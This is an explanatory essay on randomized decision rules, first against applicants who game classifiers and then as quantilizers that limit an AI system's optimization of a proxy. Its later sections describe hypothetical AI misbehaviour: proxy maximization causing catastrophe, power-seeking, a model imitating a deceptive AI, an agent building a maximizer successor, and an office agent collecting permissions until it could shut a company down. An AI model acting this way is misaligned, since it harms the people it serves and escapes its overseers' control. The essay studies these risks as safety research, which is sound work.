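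Researchers call this problem strategic classification. In the standard model, the decision-maker publishes a rule, and each applicant changes their features if acceptance is worth the money or effort required. According to Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, most of this work assumes that applicants know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly, and that the decision-maker knows how much money or effort each change requires. Real applicants seldom know the full rule. Much of the work also treats every change as gaming, although a student who studies harder for an admissions test may become better qualified.

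### Replacing a cutoff with rising odds

The idea of using chance against this kind of gaming comes largely from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020). In one of its examples, scores run from 1 to 100, and only people whose true score is 50 or more are qualified. Raising a score by one point uses up a third of the value of acceptance and doesn't make anyone better qualified.

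Suppose there is one applicant at each score. If the published cutoff is 50, the applicants at 48 and 49 find it worthwhile to raise their scores to 50, and the classifier wrongly accepts both. The applicant at 47 stays put, because reaching 50 would use up the whole benefit of acceptance and people in the model don't move when they have nothing to gain.

The decision-maker can respond by raising the cutoff to 52. The applicant at 49 now gives up, so the classifier makes no mistakes. But the applicants at 50 and 51, who were already qualified, have to work to reach 52, and Braverman and Garg count that effort as a loss.

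Alternatively, the decision-maker can raise the chance of acceptance gradually as scores increase. It rejects everyone up to 48, accepts the applicant at 49 with probability 1/3 and the one at 50 with probability 2/3, and accepts everyone from 51 up. An extra point then adds at most 1/3 to anyone's chance of acceptance, which equals the effort needed to gain the point, so nobody benefits from changing a score. The table measures effort in units of the value of acceptance to an applicant.

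| Rule | Expected wrong decisions | Effort by qualified applicants | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept from 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Accept from 52 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Odds rise from 49 to 51 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

Braverman and Garg prove that in their model, some rule that gives nobody a reason to change minimizes the total loss. Under any rule, each applicant has a net payoff equal to their chance of acceptance after the best possible change, minus the effort that change takes. A new rule can accept each applicant with a probability equal to that payoff, with no change required. Unqualified applicants get in no more often than before. Qualified applicants may get in less often, but they save at least as much in effort as they lose in chances.

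The proof applies to a single feature. It assumes that lowering a score takes no effort and that one big change never takes more effort than the same change made in steps. It also requires the decision-maker to give the effort of qualified applicants at least as much weight as wrong decisions. In the example, a decision-maker who gave that effort less than two-thirds as much weight as wrong decisions would do better with a cutoff of 52.

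If only accuracy matters, randomness helps in fewer cases, such as when the cutoff can't be raised any further. Suppose the only possible scores are 1 and 2. Half the applicants are unqualified and score 1, half are qualified and score 2, and moving from 1 to 2 takes effort worth half as much as acceptance. Any fixed rule is right only half the time, because if it accepts only people who score 2, the unqualified applicants will raise their scores to 2. A rule that accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1 is right 75% of the time, because applicants at 1 gain nothing overall by moving up.

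These rules work only if the decision-maker sticks to them. Once nobody is gaming, the decision-maker can tell from the scores exactly who is qualified, and is tempted to ignore the published odds and accept only those applicants. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists for every randomized rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. Applicants who expect the decision-maker to give in will start gaming again. A tax inspector who finds that every firm complies is similarly tempted to stop inspecting.

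Braverman and Garg propose making the data noisier, for example by restricting what the decision-maker can see. If an exam result depends partly on luck, an ordinary cutoff on the result gives people odds that rise gradually with their ability, and the decision-maker can't go back on those odds because it never sees ability directly. In the two-score example, suitable noise gives the same 75% accuracy. Noise can also make the rule fairer. Braverman and Garg analyze two equally qualified groups, one of which can game the rule more easily, and find that the most accurate single cutoff makes more mistakes about the smaller group, whichever group that is. Enough noise stops both groups from gaming, and the cutoff is then equally accurate for both.

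### Drawing a classifier for each applicant

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) study a decision-maker who publishes the odds of using each of several classifiers and then draws a new one for each applicant. The best such mixture is at least as accurate as the best single classifier, because a mixture may put all its probability on that one. They argue that it is strictly more accurate if at least two classifiers tie as the best single classifier, these make mistakes, and applicants would game them in different ways.

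Suppose a bank has two equally good models, one relying on savings and the other on employment history. Faking either feature costs 60% of what the loan is worth. If applicants know which model the bank uses, faking that feature is profitable. If the bank instead tosses a coin for each applicant, faking one feature gives only a 50% chance of benefiting, which isn't worth the 60% cost, and faking both costs more than the loan is worth. Applicants then have no financial reason to fake either.

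However, if each fake costs only 40%, applicants will fake both features and be sure of the loan, so the coin toss achieves nothing. Geary and Gouk seem to overlook this case in their proof, which relies on an even mixture. An uneven mixture would still help here. If the bank uses the first model 60% of the time, faking the second feature isn't worth the cost, and dishonest applicants succeed 60% of the time instead of always.

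Geary and Gouk also prove that a randomized classifier needs about as much training data as a fixed one.

### Knowing the odds or seeing the draw

So far, applicants have known the odds but not the result of the draw. In the one-feature example, the rising odds are equivalent to drawing a cutoff of 49, 50 or 51 with equal probability. If applicants saw the cutoff before they acted, anyone within two points of it would cross, and the classifier would make 2 wrong decisions on average instead of 0.67.

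Ahmadi, Blum and Yang's *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion about a different problem. The decision-maker has to learn the best rule as applicants arrive one by one, each picked by an adversary who knows the current odds. The aim is to keep regret low, meaning the number of mistakes beyond those that the best single candidate rule would have made.

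Suppose a generalist can present herself as any of ten kinds of specialist, and any specialist can pass as a generalist, all at no cost. There are ten candidate rules, each of which accepts one kind of specialist and nobody else. If applicants can't see the draw, the adversary can defeat any odds:

- If generalists have at least a 50% chance of acceptance, it sends an unqualified specialist, who can pass as a generalist.
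- If some kind of specialist has at least a 50% chance, it sends an unqualified specialist of that kind.
- If nobody has a 50% chance, it sends a qualified generalist, who will probably be rejected.

The decision-maker is therefore wrong at least half the time. But for each of these applicants, at most one of the ten rules would be wrong, so the best rule is wrong at most 10% of the time. This gap remains no matter how many applicants the decision-maker sees.

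If the decision-maker instead draws one of the ten rules at random and shows it to the applicant, a qualified generalist can present herself as the right kind of specialist and get in. An unqualified specialist has only a one in ten chance of getting in, because the rule has to favor his specialty. If the draw were hidden, the generalist would have to guess which specialty to present.

The draw serves a different purpose in each problem. Braverman and Garg use it to stop applicants from gaming, so applicants must not see the result too early. Ahmadi and colleagues use it against the adversary who picks the applicants, and they let applicants see the result because some qualified people also need to adapt. They show that even when a rule gives nobody a reason to change, their adversary can make it err about a quarter of the time. This doesn't contradict Braverman and Garg's results, which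 are averages over a known population.

When applicants see the result of the random draw, Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithms reduce the average regret per applicant towards zero. Some of these algorithms accept everyone at randomly chosen moments. Applicants who are sure to get in have no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees the true ones.

In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) improve on this result by showing that regret need only grow with the square root of the number of applicants, the same rate as if nobody gamed the classifier. A hundred times as many applicants would then bring about ten times as much regret, compared with at least 32 times under the earlier guarantee. But they also prove that if one of the candidate rules is perfect, a randomized learner that sees enough applicants can't beat the known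 minimum number of mistakes for a learner that doesn't use chance.

Both papers assume that the decision-maker knows every change an applicant could make and learns afterwards whether each decision was right. The second assumption is unrealistic for a bank, which never finds out whether someone it rejected would have repaid.

All these results are theorems about idealized applicants. Podimata cites many studies of people adapting to real decision rules, but none of the four theoretical papers tests a randomized classifier on real applicants. There is very little evidence of how well such a classifier would work in practice.

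### Partial lotteries over machine scores

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, want to add chance out of fairness to the people a classifier scores, whether or not anyone games the classifier.

The argument starts from the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, Broome thinks fairness requires giving them equal chances. It would be strange if a patient with a only slightly weaker claim deserved no chance at all, so he proposes a lottery in which patients with stronger claims get better odds.

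Machine scores are also uncertain estimates of people's claims. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still classify a particular person differently, so whether that person gets a job interview may depend on which model the employer happened to choose.

This uncertainty does more harm when many organizations use the same system. An employer with an odd reason for rejecting someone keeps that person out of one job, but a widely used model with the same flaw can shut the person out of a whole industry. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring-software vendor, HireVue. Suppose three employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview. If each employer instead held its own lottery among all the applicants, the number of interviews would be the same,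 but only 42% of applicants would get none.

A full lottery would ignore useful information, so Jain and colleagues propose partial ones. In one version, the top scorers receive half the places outright, and a weighted draw among people near the usual cutoff fills the rest. In simulations with a quarter of applicants selected, this reduced the average expected quality of those selected by about 2%, but when there were at least three decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%.

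They also tried the idea on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They imagined a program for people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year, with places for a quarter of the people in the data. When the places went to those with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of the people chosen did stay unemployed that long. The partial lottery lowered this rate by only 0.8%.

Using the draw where models disagree worked better than using it near the cutoff. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different random samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's chances depended on how many versions had ranked them there. With random forests, a common type of model, the draw decided 32% of the places, and the success rate fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. The same amount of randomness near the cutoff lowered it to 63.7%.

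The lottery performed well with little sacrifice, but these results come from old records of people who had no chance to respond to it, so they don't show whether a partial lottery would reduce gaming. It probably would somewhat, because it replaces one large jump in the odds with two smaller ones. At the bottom of the pool, a person's chance rises from zero to roughly a half, and at the top from roughly a half to certainty. Gaming would still be worthwhile for anyone near either edge who could do it easily enough. Some schools, medical schools, hospitals and research funders already use lotteries to allocate places, treatments or grants, but these don't test how people respond to randomized machine scores.

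### Clear cases and the duty to give reasons

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to Broome's lottery with the case of two patients who need the same medicine. One will die without it, and the other will only lose a finger. If the second patient wins the draw, the result seems very unfair to the first. Jain and colleagues accept this point, so their partial lottery leaves very strong and very weak claims out of the draw.

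Clear cases are harder to exempt from a draw when its purpose is to prevent gaming. In the example with scores from 1 to 100, acceptance was worth the effort of gaining three points, so the odds could climb from zero to certainty within three points. If acceptance were worth the effort of gaining 50 points, the climb would have to take about 50 points, and someone who scored 30 would still have roughly a one in ten chance. Randomness therefore causes the most mistakes where gaming takes the least effort, which is also where fixed cutoffs are easiest to game.

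The law may also prevent randomized decisions. Braverman and Garg note that some institutions may have to treat applicants with identical features identically, and Geary and Gouk suggest that regulators may need to reconsider such rules. A bank that used a lottery could still tell a rejected borrower her score and her odds, and she could use these to correct errors in her record. But if another borrower with the same score got the loan, the only reason the bank could give her would be the draw. She would also have to trust that the draw was honest, since a dishonest official could blame bad luck for a deliberate rejection. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice because a court should judge each defendant on the facts and not in comparison with others.

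### Applying again

A random rule can also favor people who can afford to keep trying. Braverman and Garg point out that richer students can take a university admissions test several times. If each attempt brings a new random draw, or if exam scores depend partly on luck, these students have more chances than equally qualified students who can pay for only one attempt.

Repeated attempts also weaken the protection against gaming. The rising odds protect a decision by giving an unqualified applicant only a small chance of getting in, but enough independent attempts make success likely, as they did for workers with many H-1B registrations. A single decision-maker can prevent this by limiting attempts or reusing the result of an applicant's first draw.

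Neither remedy works as easily when people can apply to many organizations. Jain and colleagues want employers to draw independently, so that someone whom one employer wrongly rejects has a real chance with the next. But independent draws also give an unqualified applicant a new chance each time. If the employers shared a single draw to prevent this, the same people would again be rejected everywhere.

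## Quantilizers: the rule, its guarantee and its conditions

A quantilizer uses randomness to limit an AI system's own search for a high score, whereas randomized classifiers use it against applicants who raise their own scores. Taylor's paper on the idea appeared in the papers of AAAI's 2016 workshop on *AI, Ethics, and Society*. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted base distribution. In its basic form, this rule covers a single decision.

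### What a maximizer gives up

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example of how maximizing a proxy can do harm even when nobody is cheating. Suppose the value of a world is the sum of its happiness, *x*, and its beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. The world starts with 3 of each, for a value of 6. An agent that can measure only happiness, and maximizes it, will take every resource away from beauty. The world ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so its value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

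Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose model Neth uses, proved that when features compete for resources in this way, maximizing a proxy that ignores some of them eventually drives all the ignored features to their lowest possible level. The result can still be better overall, since a world that started with 2 of each feature would improve slightly, from 4 to 4.25. But Neth shows that maximizing the proxy must end in a loss if some unmeasured feature matters so much that any world with the minimum of it is worse than the present one.

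In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent that maximizes almost any fixed measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information about her preferences. Random behavior is safe under the same conditions, because it takes skill to do that much damage. For example, a coding agent that took random actions on a power company's software would struggle to get even one change accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can both prevent catastrophe and produce valuable results.

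One remedy is to stop maximizing the proxy once things start to get worse. Neth finds this plausible but points out that someone has to notice the decline, which is hard if the effects are delayed or nobody can measure them. A quantilizer doesn't depend on anyone noticing, because its limit is set before it acts.

### The rule for a single decision

Write γ(*a*) for the base probability of an action *a*, and *U*(*a*) for its expected proxy score. The quantilizer ranks the actions from the highest score to the lowest. It then adds up their base probabilities from the top until the total reaches *q*. Its own probability of taking action *a*, written *Q*(*a*), is

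- γ(*a*)/*q* if the action ranks above the point where the total reaches *q*
- whatever probability is left over, if the action is the one at that point
- zero if the action ranks lower.

Suppose a person would take the highest-scoring action 5% of the time, the next one 10% of the time, and something worse the other 85%. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the best action with probability 0.05/0.1, or 50%. The second action fills the rest of the top tenth, so it gets the remaining 50%.

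When *q* is 1, the quantilizer samples actions from the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

### Why expected harm grows by at most 1/*q*

The probability cap follows from the three cases. An action above the cutoff becomes exactly 1/*q* times as likely as it was, and an action below it becomes impossible. For the action at the cutoff, its base probability and those of everything above it add up to at least *q*. Dividing them all by *q* would therefore give a total of at least 1, so the probability left over for this action can't exceed γ(*a*)/*q*. In every case,

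*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the action's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the proxy ignores, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the person it imitates, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times.

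The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, or why. MIRI gives the example of a system told to reduce cancer rates, which could do so by giving people some other fatal disease. The designer may never have thought of this, so the proxy may give it a high score. But if the people whose behavior the base distribution describes would almost never do it, the quantilizer is unlikely to do it either.

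*SPoRt* (2025) applies the same cap to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. If a new policy never makes an action more than α times as likely as a base policy does, its chance of breaking a safety rule in a single step is at most α times the base policy's. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know how the environment works, but the factor compounds over several steps.

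Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions with proxy scores from 1 to 1,000. The highest-scoring action does hidden damage of 1,000,000, and the others do none.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Chance of the harmful action | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 500.5 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 950.5 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 995.5 | 10% | 100,000 |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

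The 0.1-quantilizer gets 95% of the maximizer's score with 1% of its expected damage. In this example, the harmful action is in the worst possible place in the ranking. If it had ranked in the bottom 90%, the 0.1-quantilizer would never have taken it.

### An adversary who moves before the draw

The cap shows that a quantilizer limits harm, but other policies might limit it equally well and score higher. Taylor's optimality theorem rules this out. It is easiest to understand as a game between the designer and an adversary:

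1. The designer announces a policy, that is, a probability for each action.
2. The adversary decides how much hidden cost each action has. The only restriction is that the average cost under the base distribution can't exceed some amount *k*.
3. The policy draws an action, and the designer pays its hidden cost.

The adversary does best by putting all the cost on a single action. An action with base probability γ(*a*) can have a cost of *k*/γ(*a*) without breaking the limit, and the policy takes it with probability *P*(*a*). The expected cost is therefore *k* × *P*(*a*)/γ(*a*), so the adversary picks the action whose probability the policy increases by the largest factor.

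To keep the worst-case loss below *k*/*q*, the designer must therefore keep every action's factor at or below 1/*q*. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within that limit by giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding randomness to a maximizer limits harm much less effectively than quantilizing does. In the example with 1,000 actions, a policy that tosses a coin to decide whether to take the top action or sample from the base distribution has an average score of about 750. But it takes the harmful action slightly more than half the time, so its expected damage is 500,500. The 0.1-quantilizer has a higher average score and about a fiftieth of the expected damage.

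This protection depends on the adversary moving before the action is drawn. If it could wait for the draw, it would assign a loss of 1,000,000 to whichever action came up, and every policy would lose that amount, including the base distribution. Applicants defeat a randomized classifier in much the same way when they see the randomly drawn cutoff before they act.

The game is a way to work out how bad things could be if the proxy's errors were in the worst place, though most uses of a quantilizer involve no real adversary. One commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* considers the optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work, since many methods keep a system close to a safe policy. On this view, quantilizing makes sense when a safe policy is easy to specify but little can be known about the hidden cost except that it is never negative.

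The game also shows why the system has to draw at random. A system that avoids the top of the ranking but always takes the same action, such as the one at the 90th percentile, is as bad in the worst case as one that always takes the top action. With 1,000 equally likely actions, either choice makes one action 1,000 times as likely as before, and with a million actions the factor is a million. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends this to continuous choices, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Any exact angle has a base probability of zero, so the adversary can attach unlimited harm to it without changing the average harm under the base distribution. The same problem affects methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behavior.

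This is a very pessimistic way to judge a steering system. If turning the wheel by exactly 12 degrees causes a crash, turning it by 12.01 degrees probably does too, and drivers in the base distribution would have run into the problem. A designer who knows that harm changes smoothly between similar actions could give some guarantee for a fixed choice. That assumption is less reliable for computer code, where changing one character can make a harmless program destructive.

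### When imitation or maximization is better

The proof assumed that hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy may overstate an action's value but can't understate it. Carey drops this assumption and splits an action's true value into its proxy score and a hidden value, which can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden value averages at least −*k* under the base distribution. This means people's ordinary behavior already avoids most of the harms the proxy leaves out.

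The best policy then depends on what else she knows about hidden value:

| Limits on hidden value | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Upper limit only | A quantilizer with a suitable *q* |
| Lower limit only | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more |
| No limits | Imitating |

If hidden value can't exceed some amount *c*, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

average proxy score − *k*/*q* − (1/*q* − 1) × *c*

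The last term is included because hidden benefits can offset hidden harm in the average. If 999 of the same 1,000 actions have a hidden benefit of 10 each and the top-scoring one has a hidden cost of 14,990, the average under the base distribution is only −5. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the harmful action and discards 900 of the beneficial ones, so its average hidden value falls to −140. Without hidden benefits, a base average of −5 could become no worse than −50. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

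Now suppose no action can have a hidden cost above 300, hidden benefits have no limit, and *k* is 5. A maximizer is guaranteed at least 1,000 − 300 = 700, while imitation guarantees only 495.5. The adversary can give every action in the 0.1-quantilizer's pool a hidden cost of 300 and offset this with hidden benefits for actions outside the pool. The quantilizer then gets 650.5, less than the maximizer, because it incurs the same hidden cost but has a lower average score. If hidden costs could reach 600, the maximizer's guarantee would fall to 400 and imitation would be the best choice.

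If an adversary can assign actions costs and benefits of any size, any policy that differs from the base distribution can do unlimited expected harm. Such a policy must take some action more often than people do and another less often. The adversary can give the first an enormous cost and the second an enormous benefit, chosen so that they cancel out in expectation under the base distribution but not under the new policy.

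A quantilizer's guarantee allows hidden costs of any size, as long as they are rare enough in the base distribution, but it requires a limit on hidden benefits. This condition is easy to get backwards, as one commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* does by saying that hidden cost must have an upper limit.

That condition seems reasonable for a narrow task whose benefits are easy to list, such as sorting parcels, but less so for an AI system with broad responsibilities. Ordinary human decisions have many good side effects that nobody measures, and the designer would have to show that favoring decisions with high proxy scores doesn't make those effects less common. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, where they beat maximizers but often did no better than imitation.

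### Choosing *q*

If hidden value is never positive, the designer can choose *q* by weighing the proxy score against the worst-case damage. The table compares the two for the same 1,000 actions, with *k* equal to 5 and value and damage in the same units.

| *q* | Average proxy score | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 500.5 | 5 | 495.5 |
| 0.5 | 750.5 | 10 | 740.5 |
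| 0.1 | 950.5 | 50 | 900.5 |
| 0.01 | 995.5 | 500 | 495.5 |
| 0.001 (maximizer) | 1,000 | 5,000 | −4,000 |

The best choice is *q* = 0.1. At 0.01 the guarantee is already no better than imitation's, because the slightly higher score doesn't make up for a tenfold increase in the worst-case cost.

This calculation requires an estimate of *k*, which is the average of something the designer has failed to measure. If the true figure were 50 instead of 5, the guarantee at *q* = 0.1 would be 450.5, the same as for imitation. If it were 1,000, as in the earlier example, the guarantee would be negative for every *q*, and it would be safer not to run the system. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also asks how anyone could estimate the expected error or settle on an acceptable level of risk.

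*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimizing a proxy starts to backfire, and concludes that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on optimization. A quantilizer provides such a limit, but if the paper is right about the breaking point, any value of *q* will be partly a guess. A cautious designer would choose a larger *q* than her best estimate suggests, because the guarantee falls much less when *q* is too large than when it is too small. In the table, the guarantee falls by 160 when *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but by 405 when *q* drops from 0.1 to 0.01.

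### Where does the base distribution come from?

Everything so far depends on a base distribution whose average harm is low. Nobody can write one down explicitly for a complicated task.

A uniform base distribution, which gives every possible action the same probability, is simple, but there is no reason to trust the result. Most random strings of commands do nothing useful, and the few that score well may have little in common with what a person would do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with this base distribution in its analysis of decision rules that tend to seek power. If most of an agent's possible outcomes involve controlling many resources, choosing evenly among the best-scoring outcomes will often pick one of those, whatever the goal.

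The more natural approach is to train a model on what people do and sample from it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a language model trained on human text to continue a description of how a good person would carry out the task. But the model might imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good. Describing the person as extremely capable too produces better plans, but it also makes the model more likely to imitate, for example, a brilliant biologist whose invention makes it easier to engineer a pandemic.

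Prompts like these weaken the guarantee before any ranking. If a prompt matches one in a million human texts, some outputs may be a million times as likely after the prompt as they are in human writing overall. The prompt therefore acts like a quantilizer with *q* equal to one in a million. Carey made this point in a 2021 post, *RyanCarey's Shortform*, and concluded that any quantilizer guarantees for language models are very weak. The designer can avoid this weakening only if she has a separate reason to trust what the model writes after that prompt.

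A quantilizer can also multiply errors in the learned model. If a harmful action is 100 times as likely under the model as it is among real people, a 0.1-quantilizer could make it 1,000 times as likely. Commenters on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggest starting from a language model before any reinforcement learning, because a model at that stage comes closest to predicting human text. AI takeovers and poisonings are probably far more common in novels and films than in ordinary life, and one commenter warns that training data full of fiction can skew a model's predictions of what people would do.

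### Catastrophes already in the base distribution

*Embedded Agency* compares the available actions to a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Picking an apple at random is very likely safe, but searching as carefully as possible for the best-looking one could turn up the rotten one. The comparison assumes that few apples are rotten. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.001-quantilizer could cause one as often as once in a thousand, if every disastrous action also had a very high proxy score.

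A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers this more important than the choice of *q*, and expects the main danger to come from training data that was never safe. The post gives the example of a model that role-plays a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and capable biologist. Such an output might be extremely rare in the base distribution and still get an excellent score. A designer who can recognize some of these outputs can remove them before the draw, but the cap is mainly meant to limit the risk from those she can't recognize.

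An agent that only needs a good enough result might get it by building another AI system, a maximizer, to do the work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the action is very rare in the base distribution, however well it would score. This is a good answer if the base distribution describes accountants, but a much weaker one if it describes machine-learning engineers, who routinely train systems to maximize scores. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too.

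### A thousand versions of the same bad action

A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* gives their children points for trying new foods, which leads to arguments about whether a trivial change makes an old food new. Couldn't a superintelligent system similarly fill the pool with thousands of slightly different versions of an effective but dangerous action?

The answer depends on what determines the probabilities. Another commenter replies that the system samples from a learned model of what people do and doesn't write the list itself. In that case, extra versions of a plan don't make it more likely to be sampled from the model. If a person would choose a harmful plan once in 1,000 decisions, and there are 1,000 ways to word it, the wordings have an average probability of one in a million but a combined probability of still only one in 1,000. The cap applies to groups of actions as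 well as single ones, so a 0.1-quantilizer will choose some version of the plan at most 1% of the time.

The answer changes if the designer lists the options and gives each entry the same probability. Suppose the list has 999 harmless actions and 1,000 versions of the harmful one, and every harmful version scores higher than every harmless action. The harmful action makes up about half the base distribution and fills the top tenth, so a 0.1-quantilizer is certain to take it, just as a maximizer would be. The H-1B lottery had the same weakness when it drew registrations instead of people.

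Merging near-identical entries would help, but someone has to decide which entries count as the same, and a system could still fill the pool by making its versions look different. It is safer to keep the system that benefits from a high score away from the process that generates the options.

### Tasks that ordinary actions can't achieve

The cap limits good actions as strictly as bad ones. If people in the base distribution would succeed at a task with probability *s*, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most *s*/*q*. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a system that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

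Suppose one in a million human attempts at a hard research problem would succeed. To have even a 50% chance, a quantilizer needs a *q* of two in a million or less. This makes any harmful action up to 500,000 times as likely as before. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common disasters are compared with successes:

- If one attempt in a billion would be disastrous, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most 0.05%.
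- If one attempt in a million would be disastrous, the limit rises to 50%.

For this reason a quantilizer may still be useful for some very hard tasks, but only if the designer can estimate the probability of extremely rare disasters. She could hardly estimate it by watching people work, because she would need to see billions of attempts.

The search also takes a lot of computation. A system that samples actions until it finds one in the top 0.0002% needs about 500,000 samples on average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is a poor use of computing power, because the selection is equivalent to only about 19 successive halvings of the pool. The post suggests that larger models with more training would probably achieve more for the same money.

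A commenter on the post accepts that quantilizing can't make a model of human behavior safer than it already is, but says quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't imitate people at all. The commenter considers quantilizers safer than those systems if the training data really is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. This fairly modest use would cover a task that competent people usually manage, where the designer wants results closer to their best work than to their average.

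Some proposals try to get more out of the idea. MIRI describes a variant by Taylor called targeted impact, in which the designer requires low impact only within a restricted domain and lets the system have large effects elsewhere. Another commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its typical output gradually improves, but doesn't know whether this would be safer. The post's author finds it better than asking directly for superhuman work, but not very comforting, because a model could drift from an average human to a dangerous system without any sudden change. The original guarantee would also lapse, because the cap would be relative to the model's own earlier behavior instead of a person's.

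### Discarding the highest scores as well

If the most dangerous actions have the highest scores, the system could exclude those too. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* proposes, for example, drawing actions from between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

In the example with 1,000 actions, cutting off the top 10 leaves the system to draw from the 90 actions ranked 11th to 100th. It never takes the harmful one, and its average score only falls from 950.5 to 945.5. But this depends on knowing where the harm is. If the harmful action ranked 50th instead, the system would take it once in 90 draws on average, and the expected damage would be 11,111, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer. Against an adversary who can put the harm anywhere, cutting off the top gives a lower score and a weaker guarantee.

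Commenters disagree about which case is more realistic. One commenter, replying to the proposal, says that cutting off the top is fine if most of the risk comes from freak cases that reach the 99.99th percentile and the task needs nothing better than the 99th. Another, answering a similar suggestion on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, expects the slightly lower range to usually contain bad actions as well.

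In another reply to the same proposal, a commenter explains that it can be best to leave out the top of the ranking if the proxy becomes less accurate quickly enough there. A designer who knows the full statistical distribution of the proxy's errors can calculate which percentile has the highest expected true value and always take the action there, without a random draw. But the commenter warns that the result is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about that distribution, especially when large errors are fairly common.

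## Quantilizers and target-seeking agents over many decisions

A quantilizer that makes one decision causes at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of the people it imitates. But an AI agent that runs an office or maintains software makes thousands of decisions, and the early ones affect the later ones. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Ten draws or one

Suppose an office program can request access to one more company system each day for ten days. Each permission is harmless by itself, but a program with all ten could shut the company down. A human assistant would make each request with probability 10%, independently of the others, so the chance of making all ten is one in ten billion.

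More access makes the work faster, so the request gets the highest proxy score every day and makes up exactly the top tenth of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes a new draw each day will therefore always make the request and end up with all ten permissions. Each draw can make an action at most 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, but these limits multiply. Over *n* separate draws, a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely, which is 10¹⁰ here.

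The designer could instead rank whole ten-day plans and draw once from the top tenth. The cap of 10 then applies to the plan as a whole, so the program's chance of collecting all ten permissions is at most one in a billion.

This greatly reduces performance. Suppose human choices have daily proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over ten days, separate draws at *q* = 0.1 give an average total of 9.5 out of 10. A single draw from the best tenth of whole plans averages only about 6.6, because hardly any human plan is excellent on all ten days. The designer could also keep the daily draws and make each one milder, but holding the overall factor at 10 would require a *q* of about 0.79 each day, which gives an average total of 6.0. Over 100 days, *q* would have to be about 0.98, so each draw would reject only the worst 2% of actions.

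A single draw over plans also requires a trusted distribution over plans. Records of complete projects are scarcer than records of single decisions, and small errors in a model of human behavior compound too. If a model makes each of ten harmful steps twice as likely as it is among real people, the full sequence becomes 1,024 times as likely.

### When harms only add up

The problem is much milder if each decision does separate harm. Suppose a robot sorts 1,000 parcels, and a bad decision damages only the parcel in front of it. If a human sorter does an average of $1 of hidden damage per parcel, or $1,000 in total, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much, or $10,000, and that factor stays the same however many parcels there are.

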